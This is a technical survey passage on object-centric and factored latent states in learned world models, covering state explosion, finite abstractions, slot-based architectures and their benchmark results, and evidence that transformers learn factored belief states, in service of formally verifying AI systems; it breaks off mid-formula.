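# Object-centric and factored latent states for scalable abstraction of learned world models

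## World models, state explosion and the promise of factoring

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment's state changes, usually in response to actions. Most world models keep their estimate of the situation in a latent state, an internal vector or set of vectors whose meaning is learned in training rather than specified by a designer. In an object-centric latent state, each part of that estimate describes one object in the scene. A factored state, the more general notion, is divided into components that each have their own values and need not be objects. A state held as one vector with no built-in division is monolithic. The difference matters for proving that a system with a world model is safe, because each object in the scene multiplies the number of situations a proof must cover. Factoring seems to offer a way for each object to add to the work of the proof instead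 of multiplying it.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, illustrate the basic idea with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. The model is a floor plan with the robot's place marked on it, and that is enough to determine how the robot moves. They also warn that the phrase "world model" is overloaded, and their own criteria ask only that a network represent the present state of the world. People who build agents usually want prediction as well. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes this stronger sense in two formulas. An agent has a history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t)$ of observations and actions; the model compresses the history into a latent state and predicts the next one:

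$$z_t = \phi(h_t), \qquad p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The history matters because a single camera frame rarely shows everything. The latent state must include an estimate of the position of a mug hidden behind a cereal box, for example. The ideal estimate is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far, $b_t = p(s_t \mid h_t)$. With known transition, observation and reward models, an exact belief state is enough to predict observations and choose the best action. According to Kim, recurrent world models approximate this belief state.

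Modern world models go back to a 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes its three parts: an encoder that compresses each observation into a compact latent state, a recurrent network that predicts future latent states, and a small controller that learns to act inside those predictions. The later Dreamer systems refined this design, and the third version trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* turns text and image prompts into photorealistic worlds that a user can explore in real time. In October 2026 AMI Labs, chaired by Yann LeCun, released H-JEPA, a hierarchical model that raised planning success on a simulated maze task from 18% to 73%, according to Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026). However, prediction errors still compound, and *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues,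 2026) lists this among the field's persistent problems.

### Why a verifier wants a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a programme for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is needed because the harms to be ruled out are events in the world, so the verifier needs a description of how the world responds to a system's outputs. The resulting proof holds only relative to the world model, so an error in the model can make the guarantee wrong.

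The need is more immediate in robotics, where most methods for safety-critical control require a well-defined state on which to plan and verify (*Pixels to Proofs*, 2026). A robot that works from camera images has no such state until something constructs one. A learned latent state can fill this gap, but it often has many dimensions and its dynamics may be inaccurate. A constraint such as "stay off the stairs" also concerns physical space, so somebody has to translate it into a region of the latent space. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes addressing this during learning by having agents build a symbolic abstraction suited to formal reasoning while they refine their predictions.

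### Finite abstractions

Model checking, the best-established automatic verification method, searches a finite graph of states, but a latent vector of real numbers has infinitely many possible values. Model checking can instead be applied to a finite abstraction, a finite-state model that stands in for a continuous or larger system, with a stated relation or error bound between the two.

*Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, gives the standard definition of abstraction. A function $\alpha$ maps each state of the concrete system to a state of the abstract one and must meet three conditions. It must map the initial state to the initial state. Every concrete transition from $s$ to $t$ must have an abstract counterpart from $\alpha(s)$ to $\alpha(t)$. And $s$ and $\alpha(s)$ must agree on all the facts that the abstract system tracks, such as "the gripper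 is touching the glass". Any property of all possible futures, such as "the glass never falls", therefore holds in the concrete system if it holds in the abstract one. The converse fails because merging states can create paths that the real system could never take. A model checker may then report a spurious counterexample, and the usual remedy is to split some abstract states and try again.

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, carried out the whole procedure in a learned latent space. They trained an encoder under restrictions that let them map goal and unsafe regions soundly into the latent space. They then divided it into cells and drew an arrow from each cell to every cell that the learned dynamics, widened by an error bound, might reach. In their most striking example, they compressed the 26-dimensional state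 of a robot with a neural-network controller to two dimensions. They proved, with at least 99.99% confidence under their assumptions about the dynamics, that starting points covering about 48% of the latent space lead to the goal without a collision. Building the abstraction took about an hour and three quarters.

Without compression, such an abstraction scales poorly because its size grows exponentially with dimension. Ten cells per axis means 100 cells in two dimensions, a million in six and $10^{26}$ in twenty-six. When Reed and colleagues tried to abstract a six-dimensional system directly, the computation took more than 3,000 seconds, and the only states they verified as reaching the goal were those already in it. Using a two-dimensional latent version of the same problem, they verified the entire latent space.

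The 26-dimensional robot is a favourable case, however, because most of its state is redundant. Twenty-four of its dimensions are range readings, and for a robot among fixed obstacles these follow from its position. A scene with many independent objects has little redundancy to remove. Ten mugs that people can push around a table separately, for example, have twenty coordinates between them, and none of these follows from the others. An encoder can still compress such a state, as Reed and colleagues did when they reduced a system with three irreducible dimensions to two. But then one latent point stands for several situations with different futures, and the latent dynamics give a set of possible successors instead of one. With ten freely moving objects, these sets would probably become so large that the abstraction would allow almost any behaviour, and almost nothing could be proved from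 it.

### Ten objects with ten states each

Suppose the abstraction has reduced each object to ten possible states, and the scene has ten objects. There are then 100 local states in all, but the joint state space, the set of all combinations of component values, has $10^{10}$ members. *State-space explosion* (Srivathsan, 2015) uses the same numbers to teach the problem to model-checking students. Adding an eleventh object brings the local states to 110 and the joint states to $10^{11}$.

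A system of $n$ processes with $m$ states each can have $m^n$ joint states. This is state explosion, which Clarke and colleagues call the major problem in model checking. No algorithm avoids it in the worst case unless P equals PSPACE, meaning that every problem solvable in polynomial memory is also solvable in polynomial time. Factoring is therefore promising only if the scenes that matter are much easier than the worst case.

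The transition matrix for the joint system is larger still. It has one row for each present state and one column for each next state, so it has $10^{20}$ entries. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, 1998) describes the classical alternative, the dynamic Bayesian network. For each action, the network has one node for each variable before the action and one for each variable after it. Arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and a missing arrow means no direct influence. Each later variable has a table that gives the probability of its next value for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. In the paper's example, spray-painting three parts has three independent effects. The network represents them with three separate tables, whereas an older notation has to list all eight combinations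 of painted and unpainted.

The arrows from present to next values form the coupling graph, which shows which present values each component's next value depends on. Suppose that each of the ten objects depends on itself and one neighbour. Each object's table then has $10 \times 10$ combinations of present values and ten possible next values, or 1,000 entries, so the ten tables together have 10,000 entries instead of $10^{20}$.

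With $k$ parents per object, counting the object itself, the tables have $n\,m^{k+1}$ entries in total. That is the 10,000 at $k=2$, a million at $k=4$, and $10^{12}$ if every object depends on every other. So how much smaller the tables get depends on the sparsity of the coupling graph as well as on dividing the state into objects. The local tables also assume that the objects' next values are independent of one another given the present state. A collision that sends two mugs off in correlated directions breaks this assumption, and the network then needs extra arrows between next values.

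### Four things that might grow by addition

The claim that factoring makes costs additive could refer to any of four quantities, and in the ten-object scene they come apart.

The count above is the length of the description. If the number of parents per object stays bounded, each new object adds one table of the same size, so the length grows additively.

Even when the transition tables are small and sparse, a compact belief state can become wrong after a single step. A general distribution over $10^{10}$ joint states takes $10^{10}-1$ numbers to specify. If the ten objects are statistically independent, ten separate distributions with nine free numbers each are enough, for a total of 90. But objects rarely stay independent once they interact. Suppose all 100 pairs of states for objects A and B are equally likely at first, and in one step A keeps its state while B moves to whatever state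 A is in. Each object alone is still equally likely to be in any of its ten states, so the product of their separate distributions gives every pair a probability of 1/100. In fact, only the ten matching pairs are possible, each with probability 1/10.

Writing the state in factored form leaves the number of joint states at $10^{10}$. Facts about the scene can lower it. If three objects are bolted to the table, $10^7$ combinations remain, and the reachability analysis of Boutilier and colleagues systematically finds such fixed variables from a known starting state. Symmetry can reduce the number more. If the ten objects are fully interchangeable, only the number of objects in each state matters, which leaves 92,378 possible combinations of counts. These reductions come from properties of the scene, which a factored description makes easier to find.

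Finally, the number of joint states is a poor predictor of how much computation a verifier needs to check a property. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, verified models with more than $10^{20}$ states when methods that listed states one by one stopped at about $10^8$. They stored sets of states as decision diagrams, which merge repeated structure, so a regular system with a vast number of states could have a small diagram. Later refinements handled more than $10^{120}$ states. However, the method does not guarantee a small diagram. For the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers, the diagram is exponentially large whatever the order of its variables.

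The shape of the coupling graph also matters here, and table size does not capture it. The ten objects could form five pairs, with each object depending on itself and its partner, or a ring, with each depending on itself and the next object. Both arrangements have exactly 10,000 table entries. To check that object 1 never enters a forbidden state in the paired scene, a verifier can search only the 100 joint states of object 1 and its partner. In the ring, every object can eventually affect object 1, so the verifier cannot safely leave any out.

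Some properties are still easy to check. Sifakis, in his part of the lecture with Clarke and colleagues, describes a tool that establishes freedom from deadlock by checking each component separately and then checking that the graph of their interactions has no cycles. He is much less hopeful about properties in general. The main compositional method proves something about each component under an assumption about its surroundings, and finding the right assumptions can take as much work as verifying the whole system at once. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) favours proof certificates, which need no finite abstraction. A certificate is a function defined on the original system whose existence is enough to establish the property, though the conditions on the function must still hold throughout the region it covers.

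Much of the dispute over factored world models comes from people using different ones of these four quantities. For the same scene, one person can correctly cite 10,000 table entries and another $10^{10}$ joint states.

The factors can be obtained in three main ways. One is to build them into the network as slots, a fixed set of latent vectors each meant to describe one object, as in the Slot Attention architecture. Another is to rely on ordinary networks to develop factored states without built-in slots. The third is to identify the objects explicitly, with a segmentation model or a program. The sceptical objection to all three is that the computation needed for verification still grows multiplicatively unless a factored abstraction with a proved error bound reduces it.

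## The case for building objects in: slot-based world models

A network that keeps a whole scene in one vector may learn to represent its objects separately, but nothing in its design makes it do so. Advocates of slots want to build this separation in, because what happens next in most scenes depends on objects and how they push, block and carry one another. If the model's state is divided the same way, what it learns from a mug hitting a bowl in one corner of a table can inform its predictions about collisions anywhere on the table, and a model trained with three mugs has a good chance of working with four. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dyn-O*, also expect such models to be more efficient and easier to interpret. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, argue that most deep networks learn distributed representations, which fail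 to capture how a scene is composed of parts.

Slots are also attractive for verification. To write a small transition table for each object, we must first find where the latent state holds that object's values, and slots provide these places by construction.

### Slot Attention step by step

Most current slot models use Slot Attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced. The module takes a set of $N$ feature vectors, usually one for each position in a grid that a vision network computes from the image, and outputs a set of $K$ slots. The designer chooses $K$, and the module samples the slots' starting values from a single Gaussian with learned mean and variance. It then repeats the following steps, three times in the original experiments.

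First, learned linear maps turn each feature vector into a key and a value, and each slot into a query, all with $D$ dimensions. The match between feature $i$ and slot $j$ is the scaled product of key and query:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, k(\text{inputs})\, q(\text{slots})^{\top} \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times K}.$$

Next, a softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one. The important choice is the direction in which they add up:

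$$\text{attn}_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{i,l}}}.$$

The sum runs over slots, so each feature's attention weights add up to 1 across the slots. In ordinary attention the sum runs over the inputs, so two slots could both concentrate on the same mug. With the sum over slots, if a patch of the mug has a score of 2 with one slot and 0 with two others, the first slot gets 79% of the patch. If a second slot's score also rises to 2, the first slot's share drops to 47%. When researchers say that slots "compete" for the input, they mean only that a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others.

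Each slot then receives a weighted mean of the values:

$$W_{i,j} = \frac{\text{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \text{attn}_{l,j}}, \qquad \text{updates} = W^{\top} v(\text{inputs}).$$

Because the update is a mean, an object that fills half the image does not produce a larger update than a small one merely by covering more patches. A gated recurrent unit, a small network whose learned gates set how much of the old vector to keep, then combines each slot with its update. An optional feedforward network refines the result. In the next round, the new slots produce new queries. A slot that began with slightly more of the mug's patches now matches the mug better, and its share tends to grow. Locatello and colleagues compare the procedure to soft k-means clustering. The compute required is proportional to $T \cdot D \cdot N \cdot K$ for $T$ rounds, so it grows linearly with the number of slots.

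Nothing in these steps mentions objects. In the unsupervised version the training signal comes from reconstruction. A decoder turns each slot separately into an image $\hat{x}_j$ and a mask $m_j$, normalises the masks across slots so that they sum to one at every pixel, and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j \odot \hat{x}_j \Big\rVert^2 .$$

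A slot has limited capacity, so it can describe one coherent object more easily than scattered fragments of several. Researchers hope that training a model to reconstruct scenes will therefore lead it to give each object its own slot, although the loss has no term that rewards this. Natural scenes are much harder, but on rendered scenes with up to six simple shapes, the masks agreed with the true objects at 98.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Agreement fell to 60.4 when an ordinary feedforward network produced the slots instead.

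### Why slots are exchangeable

All slots share the same maps, recurrent unit and starting distribution. Locatello and colleagues prove that reordering the initial slots therefore reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Any slot can bind to any object, and all slots describe their objects in a common format. Random initialisation also lets a user run the module with more slots than it had in training.

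The drawback is that slot numbers are arbitrary. A property such as "object 1 never enters a forbidden state" requires knowing which slot holds object 1, both now and twenty steps later. Video models usually start each frame from the previous frame's slots to keep each object in the same slot. Even so, *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) uses Hungarian matching instead of slot order to compare a predicted scene with a goal. This algorithm finds the pairing of slots with the lowest total distance.

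Exchangeability reduces the $10^{10}$ joint states to 92,378 only if the objects are fully interchangeable. If they are distinguishable, each slot must record which object it holds as well as that object's state, so each of the $10^{10}$ scenes appears in $10!$, or 3,628,800, different orders. If the transition function treats all orders alike, a verifier can keep one order per scene, but this only removes the redundancy that the slots introduced and brings the count back to $10^{10}$. Any further saving has to come from objects that are identical.

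### One transition function for every object

The common format lets a single function predict every slot. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, set the pattern with a model called C-SWM, which predates Slot Attention. A convolutional network produces one feature map per object, and a shared encoder turns each map into a vector $z^k$. The transition model is a graph network, with a node for each object and an edge for each ordered pair:

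$$e^{(i,j)} = f_{\text{edge}}([z^i, z^j]), \qquad \Delta z^j = f_{\text{node}}\Big(\big[z^j, a^j, \textstyle\sum_{i \neq j} e^{(i,j)}\big]\Big).$$

The edge function computes a message about the effect of object $i$ on object $j$. The node function takes object $j$'s state, the action applied to it and the sum of its incoming messages, and outputs the change in state, $\Delta z^j$. The next state is $z^j + \Delta z^j$.

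Kipf and colleagues trained the model without reconstructing images, because a pixel loss can ignore something small and important, such as a bullet in a video game. They used a contrastive loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k d\big(z_t^k + \Delta z_t^k,\; z_{t+1}^k\big) + \max\Big(0,\; \gamma - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k d\big(\tilde{z}^k, z_{t+1}^k\big)\Big).$$

Here $d$ is squared distance, $\tilde{z}$ is the encoding of a random state from the data, and $\gamma$ is a margin, set to 1. The first term pulls the prediction towards the encoding of the state that actually followed. Alone, it would reach zero if the encoder gave every image the same vector. The second term prevents this by penalising random states whose encodings fall within the margin.

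The two functions have the same weights whether the scene has five objects or fifty. By contrast, a single dense layer that reads and writes the whole state as one vector needs about 1.6 million weights for ten objects of 128 numbers each, and about 6.6 million for twenty. Because the two functions are shared across objects, an eleventh object adds no parameters, so the model's description is shorter than it would be if each object added its own.

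The number of messages grows quadratically with the number of objects, because every object receives one from every other. Ten objects need 90 messages and twenty need 380. Kipf and colleagues note that connecting only nearest neighbours would make the growth linear, but they left this for later work. Since the graph is complete, the architecture also allows every object to depend on every other, so small transition tables would be justified only if the model learned sparse dependencies.

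C-SWM's edge function takes two objects at a time, which ought to help a verifier. With ten local states per object, the function has 100 possible inputs however many objects there are, so a verifier could bound its output once and reuse that bound for every pair. But the outputs are then summed over an object's neighbours. Adding up the worst case for each neighbour ignores the fact that they cannot all be in the worst place at once, so the bound on the sum gets looser with each added object.

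In the original C-SWM experiments, Kipf and colleagues also supplied the actions already sorted by object, so the model did not have to learn which object each action moved. Biza, Platt and colleagues (2022), in *Binding Actions to Objects in World Models*, removed this information in a grid world of five shapes and specified each action by position and direction. C-SWM then ranked the true next state first in only 28.7% of one-step predictions, and all its slots carried the same information, so having separate slots was evidently not enough to make the model separate the objects. Adding a mechanism that assigned each action to exactly one slot raised the accuracy to 98.7%.

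Later models mostly replace the graph network with a transformer. Each slot becomes a token, and self-attention lets every token use information from every other. Designers omit any encoding of a slot's position in the list, so the slots remain exchangeable. However, the attention weight from one slot to another depends on all the slots present, and stacked layers mix their information further, so the model no longer computes interactions separately for each pair.

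The quadratic growth in computation also remains. Zidan and colleagues count it as a weakness of object-centric models, which they say scale poorly with the number of objects. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) present it as an advantage in *Causal-JEPA* because they compare slots with dense features, a grid of patch vectors from a vision network, not grouped into objects. A grid of 196 patches has 38,416 pairs per frame. Their slot model needs six tokens for the same task (four slots, the action and the robot's own position readings), which have 36 pairs. Both assessments are right, because slots need much less computation than patches at the object counts researchers now use, but that computation still grows with the square of the count.

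### What the current systems achieve

Evidence for slots now extends beyond toy scenes. Wang and colleagues tested Dyn-O on seven games from Procgen, a suite of 2D video games with automatically generated levels. After training on data from 200 levels of each game, the model predicted 20 steps ahead in 500 unseen levels. Its average FVD, a distance between the statistics of real and predicted video, was 361 (lower is better). DreamerV3 scored 693, and a version of Dyn-O that used 196 image patches as its slots scored 538. In the game Caveflyer, however, DreamerV3 was better on three of the four measures. Dyn-O also had help finding objects from a pretrained segmentation model, whose masks guided its slots early in training and were then gradually phased out.

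*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses many small particles instead of a few slots and learns them from video without labels. The main baseline is a patch model with the same architecture and parameter count, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled. On Bridge, a dataset of real robot videos with language instructions, the particle model's FVD (lower is better) was 48, against 147 for the patch model. On BAIR, another robot dataset, the two were practically tied at 164. The control results were more mixed. When a robot arm had to push three cubes to their goals, the particle model succeeded in 62% of trials, while a specialised object-based policy trained separately for each task reached 89%.

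Three of the systems plan by searching for actions whose predicted outcome resembles a goal image. The most informative experiment is by Nam and colleagues, because it changes one part of the method at a time. The task, Push-T, is to push a T-shaped block into a target position. DINO-WM, which plans over dense features, succeeded in 91.3% of trials. Replacing its patches with slots while keeping its predictor cut success to 60.7%. A different predictor and training objective raised it to 76.0%. Hiding a whole object's recent history during training, so that the model had to infer that object's movement from the others, raised it to 88.7%, with about 1% as many input numbers as DINO-WM. Planning 50 trajectories took 673 seconds instead of 5,763. Slots alone therefore made the planner worse, but a training method built around them recovered nearly all of the loss. *Better Slots, Better Worlds*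 (2026) uses the same backbone to study how much slot quality matters.

Spieler and colleagues obtained their clearest gains on longer robot tasks. Slot-MPC stacked blocks in 42% of episodes and fitted a square nut in 22%, against 30% and 0% for DreamerV3. The two methods were about level on two easier tasks, pressing a button and pulling a lever. DINO-WM failed every episode of all four tasks, though under a harder protocol than its designers had used. Without its object-centric representation, Slot-MPC succeeded in only 20% of stacking episodes and 4% of nut episodes, while its button pressing hardly changed. This comparison is the best evidence among these systems that slots themselves help, although it comes from 50 episodes per task. Slot-MPC took 0.42 seconds per planning step, against 144 for DINO-WM. Part of that speed comes from optimising actions by gradient descent, since the slot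 model needed 4.2 seconds with a sampling planner.

*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking headline result. Its model succeeded in 86.1% of 108 simulated robot-arm cases, compared with 35.2% for a planner that used V-JEPA 2.1's dense features, even though that baseline received the target's true position while the arm was far away. Adding Slot-JEPA's new predictor, which retrieves useful past transitions from a memory, was alone enough to raise the baseline to 58.3%, so nearly half of the gain did not need slots. The rest came from the slots together with a planning cost that measures how far each mask still has to move.

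The remaining system, STICA, learns a policy inside its world model. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) emphasise sample efficiency in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, allowing only 100,000 environment steps. On eight Safety Gym tasks, in which an agent sees a cluttered 3D scene in first person, STICA's average return was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3 and 8.4 for the monolithic transformer model that STICA extends. DreamerV3 did much better than STICA on one of the simplest tasks. In tests on two of the tasks, the object-centric world model alone improved performance only marginally. More of the improvement came from policy and value networks that work on individual objects and learn which ones matter.

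These papers make claims about prediction, planning and sample efficiency, but not about verifiability. A proof has to bound the worst prediction error in a region of states, and an average score over test levels is a poor guide to that. Planning can also tolerate more error than a proof can. A planner executes an action or two, observes the scene again and replans, so its mistakes have little time to accumulate, whereas a proof about the next twenty steps must carry forward the possible error from every step.

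### What a slot holds, and whether it is finite

A finite abstraction needs each component to have finitely many values. Five of the six systems hold their objects in real numbers.

| System | Components | Contents of one component | Discrete part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyn-O, by Wang and colleagues | 31 to 63 slots, depending on the game | 256 real numbers, which further networks split into fixed and changing features | None |
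| Latent Particle World Models, by Daniel and colleagues | Many particles and one background | Position, size, depth, transparency and appearance | None |
| Slot-MPC, by Spieler and colleagues | 4 slots | 128 real numbers | None |
| Causal-JEPA, by Nam and colleagues | 4 slots in Push-T | 128 real numbers | None |
| Slot-JEPA, by Wen and colleagues | 16 slots in tests of visual understanding | A vector that stays fixed while planning, and a changing mask with values from 0 to 1 | None |
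| STICA, by Nishimoto and Matsubara | 5 slots | 16 variables with 8 possible values each | The whole slot |

Dividing a continuous slot into cells brings back the exponential growth that factoring was supposed to avoid, but within a single object, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the slot's dimension. A 128-dimensional slot split in only two along each dimension has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ cells.

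Some slot-based designs offer a way to reduce the number of abstract states. In particle-based designs, each particle stores its position in the image as two explicit coordinates, so a ten-by-ten grid would give 100 possible positions. A constraint on where objects may go would also be easier to state with these coordinates than with an unlabelled vector. But the model's predictions also depend on the particles' appearance features, and each particle stays near the patch where it started, so different particles would have to represent an object as it crosses the frame.

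Dyn-O's division of features into fixed and changing ones is promising for a different reason. Fixed features, like the objects bolted to the table, don't add to the number of joint states. But the division is incomplete. In the game Coinrun, Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover an object's colour values from the changing features alone, and they were right 46 to 48% of the time, compared with 23 to 27% from random features. Anyone who treated the fixed features as constant and the changing ones as the whole state would need a bound on the resulting error.

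In Slot-JEPA, only the masks change during planning. Rounding the masks so that each patch belongs to one slot would make the number of possible masks finite, but even a grid of 100 patches with 16 slots would have $16^{100}$, or about $10^{120}$, possible labelings. Wen and colleagues note that a slot may also merge several objects or cover only part of one.

STICA is the only one of the six with discrete object states. Slot Attention produces 128 numbers per slot, which parameterize 16 categorical variables with eight values each. The model samples a value for each variable and passes the samples to the decoder and the transition model. A slot can therefore take $8^{16}$ values, about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. The five slots together have about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ local states and $1.8 \times 10^{72}$ joint states. Factoring reduces the count enormously, but even the local states are far too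 many to list. Although most of the codes probably never occur, a verifier would have to prove which ones the model can reach. The symbolic methods of Burch and colleagues depend on regular structure, and there is no reason to expect any in a neural network's transition function.

The model's state also includes more than the current codes, because STICA's transformer predicts the next codes from a history of codes, actions and rewards. With the 16-step histories used in training, the codes alone allow about $10^{1156}$ combinations. The rewards and the Safety Gym actions are real numbers, so a finite abstraction of STICA would also have to divide those into cells.

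## The case that networks factor without slots

With slots, a designer decides before training how the latent state will be divided. Some researchers think this is unnecessary because a network trained only to predict what comes next already splits its latent state into factors. They think this is the most efficient way to keep track of a world made of parts, and that people can find the factors afterwards by examining the trained network. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) state this view most exactly in *Transformers learn factored representations*. Their factored world hypothesis is that training tends to give each part of the world its own low-dimensional subspace of a transformer's activations, at right angles to the others, even when a larger representation would predict better.

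A factor in this sense is any part of the process behind the data that has its own hidden state. It could be an object or the weather.

### Why a product belief stays a product

The argument is about belief states. Suppose a process has $d$ hidden states and emits a visible token $x$ at each step. For each token, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting that token. An ideal predictor keeps a belief $\eta$, a row of $d$ probabilities, and updates it after each token:

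$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of the token, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one.

Now let the process have $N$ parts, where part $n$ has $d_n$ states. The belief is a product state if the probability of every combination equals the product of the parts' separate probabilities, written $\eta = \eta_1 \otimes \dots \otimes \eta_N$. Suppose that the matrix for each token splits in the same way, $T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes \dots \otimes T_N^{(x)}$. Shai and colleagues call such parts conditionally independent, because once the token is known, each part's state changes according to its own matrix. Tensor products multiply part by part, so

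$$\Big(\bigotimes_n \eta_n\Big)\Big(\bigotimes_n T_n^{(x)}\Big) = \bigotimes_n \eta_n T_n^{(x)}.$$

The denominator splits too, into the product of the terms $\eta_n T_n^{(x)} \mathbf{1}_n$. Dividing each part by its own term gives

$$\eta' = \bigotimes_n \frac{\eta_n T_n^{(x)}}{\eta_n T_n^{(x)} \mathbf{1}_n}.$$

A belief that starts as a product therefore remains one after every token, and a predictor can update each part separately without losing information. Since the $d_n$ probabilities for part $n$ sum to one, only $d_n - 1$ of them are free. The separate beliefs need $\sum_n (d_n - 1)$ dimensions, while a general joint belief needs $\prod_n d_n - 1$. For five parts with three states each, that is $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions against $3^5 - 1 = 242$. A sixth part would add 2 dimensions to the separate beliefs and 486 to the joint one.

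The condition allows parts to influence one another as long as the influence passes through something visible. In the earlier example, object B moved to whatever state object A was in, and a product belief became wrong after one step. If A's state is hidden, no pair of separate matrices can reproduce that step. But if every observation reveals A's state, the belief stays a product, because each observation gives A and B separate update matrices. For example, when the observation is "A is in state 4", the update for A is "keep only state 4" and the update for B is "move to state 4". Similarly, the beliefs about two mugs can stay separate when the mugs collide in plain view, but a collision behind a cereal box will usually correlate them.

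Shai and colleagues note that product beliefs have measure zero among all possible joint beliefs, so a joint belief picked at random would almost certainly not be one. They also note that most updates correlate parts that started out independent. A network that stored only a separate belief about each part would then lose these correlations and predict less well.

### What transformers learn from five hidden processes

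To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues generated data from five processes running in parallel. Three were three-state hidden Markov models. The other two had three-dimensional latent spaces but could not be expressed as hidden Markov models with finitely many states. The derivation still applies to them, with more general vectors in place of probabilities. At each step, every process emitted a sub-token, and a fixed code turned the five sub-tokens into one of 432 integers. A four-layer GPT-2-style transformer with 120-dimensional activations received only these integers, with nothing to indicate that five processes had produced them.

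After training, a linear map could recover the belief about each process from the activations. A joint belief contains the same information, so the number of directions in which the activations vary is better evidence of whether the model factors. Covering 95% of the variance took about 100 principal components (directions ranked by how much of the variance they account for) before training and 11 after. Factored beliefs were predicted to need 10 and joint beliefs 135. The joint prediction is below the full joint belief's 242 dimensions because joint beliefs vary much more in some directions than in others. A 120-dimensional model can't hold the full joint belief, so Shai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 480 dimensions and found that the larger model also factored.

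They then looked for each factor's subspace by varying one process's sub-tokens while holding the other four sequences fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions, so they shared few directions. Even equal totals would not show that the subspaces were at right angles, since two lines can meet at a narrow angle and still span a plane. A direct measure of overlap fell sharply during training for every pair of factors, but only in each factor's two leading directions. The subspaces do separate, but only approximately, so a proof that treats the factors as separate would need to bound the remaining overlap.

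The transformer also factored when the processes formed a chain, where each process's rules depended on the sub-tokens emitted by the processes before it. Ten dimensions again covered 95% of the variance. Here some processes visibly influence others, which makes the result much more relevant to scenes with interacting objects than a result from five unrelated processes would be.

Shai and colleagues also tested a case that the factored belief fits poorly, by replacing the true token with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. A token that is very surprising given the belief about one process is more likely to be noise, and noise carries no information about the other four processes either. How much the token should change the belief about each process therefore depends on the beliefs about the others, so the beliefs become correlated. At every noise level, the activations first shrank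 to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to the factored form with up to 5% noise, but at 10% and above they gradually spread into more dimensions as training continued to reduce the prediction error.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring. A more mundane explanation is that the separate beliefs carry most of the information useful for prediction, so gradient descent learns them first and the correlations later. Under either explanation, a fully trained model can end up with a representation that is not factored when its world does not factor, and a verifier has to work with the fully trained model.

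The results were weaker for recurrent networks, which matters because many world models are recurrent. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions matched the transformer, with 10 components covering about 95% of the variance. With 64 dimensions, it needed about 16 components, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates, needed a similar number with only 32 dimensions. These counts are still far below the 136 components that a joint representation would need. Even a 256-dimensional recurrent network, which had room for the joint belief, ended up closer to the factored prediction.

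Keeping beliefs about hidden variables separate when they should be correlated can cause serious errors. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (Schwarcz, 2026) studies hidden variables that jointly determine the probability of each observation. It compares an ideal observer that updates the full joint belief with a "naive" one that updates each variable separately. The gap between their beliefs about the relevant variable grew with the number of observations and the number of interacting variables. With two variables, the naive observer often became more confident in a wrong answer as it saw more evidence. An LSTM trained to match the joint observer closed the gap, but a recurrent network in which only the output layer learned stayed at the naive observer's level. A small initial error in a factored belief can therefore become large, which is a problem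 for any proof that covers many time steps.

### Decomposing a given model

Shai and colleagues knew which five processes to look for because they had built them, but someone with a trained world model of a kitchen doesn't know in advance which processes to look for. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find them. It describes a world model as a transducer, a probabilistic machine with memory that turns a sequence of inputs, such as actions, into a sequence of outputs, such as observations. The researchers aim to break a large transducer into a network of smaller ones.

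Call the inputs $X$, the outputs $Y$ and the memory $R$. In a genuine transducer, the present memory state contains everything in the past that matters. Given that state and the inputs still to come, the history reveals nothing more about future outputs or memory states. Boyd and colleagues measure violations of this rule with a quantity they call intransducibility:

$$f(X \Rightarrow Y \mid R) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} I\big[R_{t+1:\infty},\, Y_{t:\infty}\,;\; Y_{0:t},\, R_{0:t},\, X_{0:t} \,\big|\, X_{t:\infty},\, R_t\big].$$

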